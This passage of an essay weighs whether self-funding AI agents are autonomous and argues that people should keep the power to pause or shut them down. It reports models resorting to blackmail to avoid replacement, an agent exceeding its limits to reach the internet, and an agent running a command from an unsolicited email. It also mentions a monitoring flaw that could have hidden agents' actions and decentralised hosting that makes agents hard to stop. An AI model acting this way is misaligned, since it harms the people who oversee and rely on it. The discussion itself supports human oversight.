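| How selective was it? | It covered the most capable models, whatever each agent had done | It singled out one company |
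| How much notice? | No advance notice that OpenAI mentioned | 76 days |
| Were there substitutes? | None for agents inside OpenAI | Yes, other companies' models, or OpenAI's through a user's own account |

Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports the first drawback, which OpenAI itself described as competitive. On substitutes, Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, said OpenAI's models handled only about 5% of Cursor's traffic. International Business Times' *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models* lists ways for users to keep reaching OpenAI's models, and Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition* (2026) reports that Anthropic promised more computing for its own models in Cursor.

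Suppose an 11-day pause reached the 100 agents without warning and they had no other model to use. They would earn nothing but also pay nothing for inference. If their only remaining cost were USD 600 a day in rent, a rough estimate is that they would lose USD 6,600 and have USD 2,400 left in reserve. Earning back the loss would take about 22 days at their usual surplus, if all their customers returned. With 76 days' notice, they would keep working while they looked for another model. By the cutoff they would have added roughly USD 22,800, more than twice their existing reserve.

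Truell said that Cursor had trusted OpenAI's platform to be "neutral infrastructure". In Rousseau's terms, he had mistaken a dependence on people for a dependence on things. The announcement alone may also have helped OpenAI get stricter terms, but neither company has said what they exchanged, so we can't tell how much the threat mattered. Pettit could cite the case as an example of a power that shaped a relationship before anyone fully used it. Carter and Kramer could answer that their account requires only that a cutoff be likely, and that after 28 August it was quite likely.

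### Spreading the power among many people

Some developers host agents so that no single party controls them. This changes the answer to the first question in the checklist, and it may make selective withdrawal harder. The agents still depend on people to make the processors, run the machines, maintain the software and buy whatever the agents sell. If enough of these people lost interest, the agents would stop, even though no one person could have stopped them alone.

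For Rousseau, spreading the power out would make depending on people more like depending on the weather. Allen and colleagues note that many cryptocurrency projects are "decentralized in name only", so each project needs checking. An investigator could look for one company that owns most of the machines, or a small group that can change the software for everyone. But where a project has succeeded in spreading the power out, nobody can easily stop an agent that is doing harm.

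### Whether people should keep the power

Whether the agents are autonomous is a separate question from whether people should be able to stop them. A tiger in a zoo is autonomous, but its keepers should still lock the gate, and it would be wrong to switch off a hospital ventilator while a patient needed it, even though the ventilator isn't autonomous. Someone could therefore accept everything the agents' defenders say and still insist on an off switch.

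The first safety argument for keeping the power to withdraw support is that nobody can yet reliably check what highly capable agents will do. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that no laboratory had solved alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the aims people intend) or monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. In October, two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, reported weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) says that OpenAI reported fixing all the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but that the evaluators had not verified the fixes.

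Self-funding makes this ignorance more dangerous because it removes an ordinary check. When somebody else pays an agent's bills, the agent stops if that person notices a problem or loses interest. A self-funding agent keeps going as long as anyone buys from it, even if its customers don't know or care what else it does. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, has described the possibility of "self-sovereign" agents that earn money, buy their own computing power and operate beyond human control.

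One possible mistake is also much worse than the other. If people wrongly pause the 100 agents for 11 days, the agents lose a few thousand dollars and perhaps some customers. If people can't pause a population that is doing serious harm, they may never be able to repair the damage. Agents survive a pause so well that it is doubtful they are precarious, but that is also a good reason for people to keep the ability to pause them.

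But people may not withdraw support if doing so would put them at a disadvantage. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in November that even a six-week delay was very substantial when leading American companies were rarely more than a few months apart. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* reports that he wants the US government to have the authority to halt development of a model too powerful to contain easily. In the same article, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI warn that even a perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control if it were far enough beyond human understanding. The objection from dependence assumes that people can withdraw support at will, which might no longer be true in the future Altman and Brockman describe.

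If agents turned out to have interests of their own, keeping the power to shut them down at will would mean dominating them. Pettit's work suggests a compromise, because he lets states keep their power over citizens as long as it is accountable to the people it affects. Rules could specify who may shut down a population of agents and on what grounds, and could require an independent review. Advance notice is harder to require, because it gives a dangerous agent time to act. In an emergency, the review would therefore have to come afterwards.

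The threat of shutdown could also make agents behave worse. Masumori and colleagues mention tests by Anthropic in which models resorted to blackmail to avoid replacement. But they propose treating alignment as compatibility between what agents need to persist and what people need. An OpenLife agent has to stay on workable terms with the platforms, people and other agents it depends on, and they think autonomy embedded in such relations might help stabilise the agents' behaviour. They report having seen no harmful escalation, seizing of resources or attempts to escape containment.

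They add that this doesn't guarantee safety, because the agents were under close human control. Good behaviour under those conditions might come from the dependence, the supervision or a lack of opportunity. The agent that reached the internet in September relied on OpenAI for everything it ran on but still exceeded its limits. This shows that dependence alone isn't enough, although it doesn't directly test the suggestion, because the agent wasn't trying to support itself.

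Dependence can also make agents too willing to accept help from strangers. One of OpenLife's agents, liv, received an access key for an online service in an unsolicited email and ran a command with it before checking who had sent the email. No disaster followed, and the agents began recording how much they trusted each contact. But an agent short of supplies has a reason to please whoever offers them, whether that is a responsible operator or a criminal. A better test of the suggestion would offer agents both honest and harmful ways to get what they need, inside a simulation that people could stop at any time.
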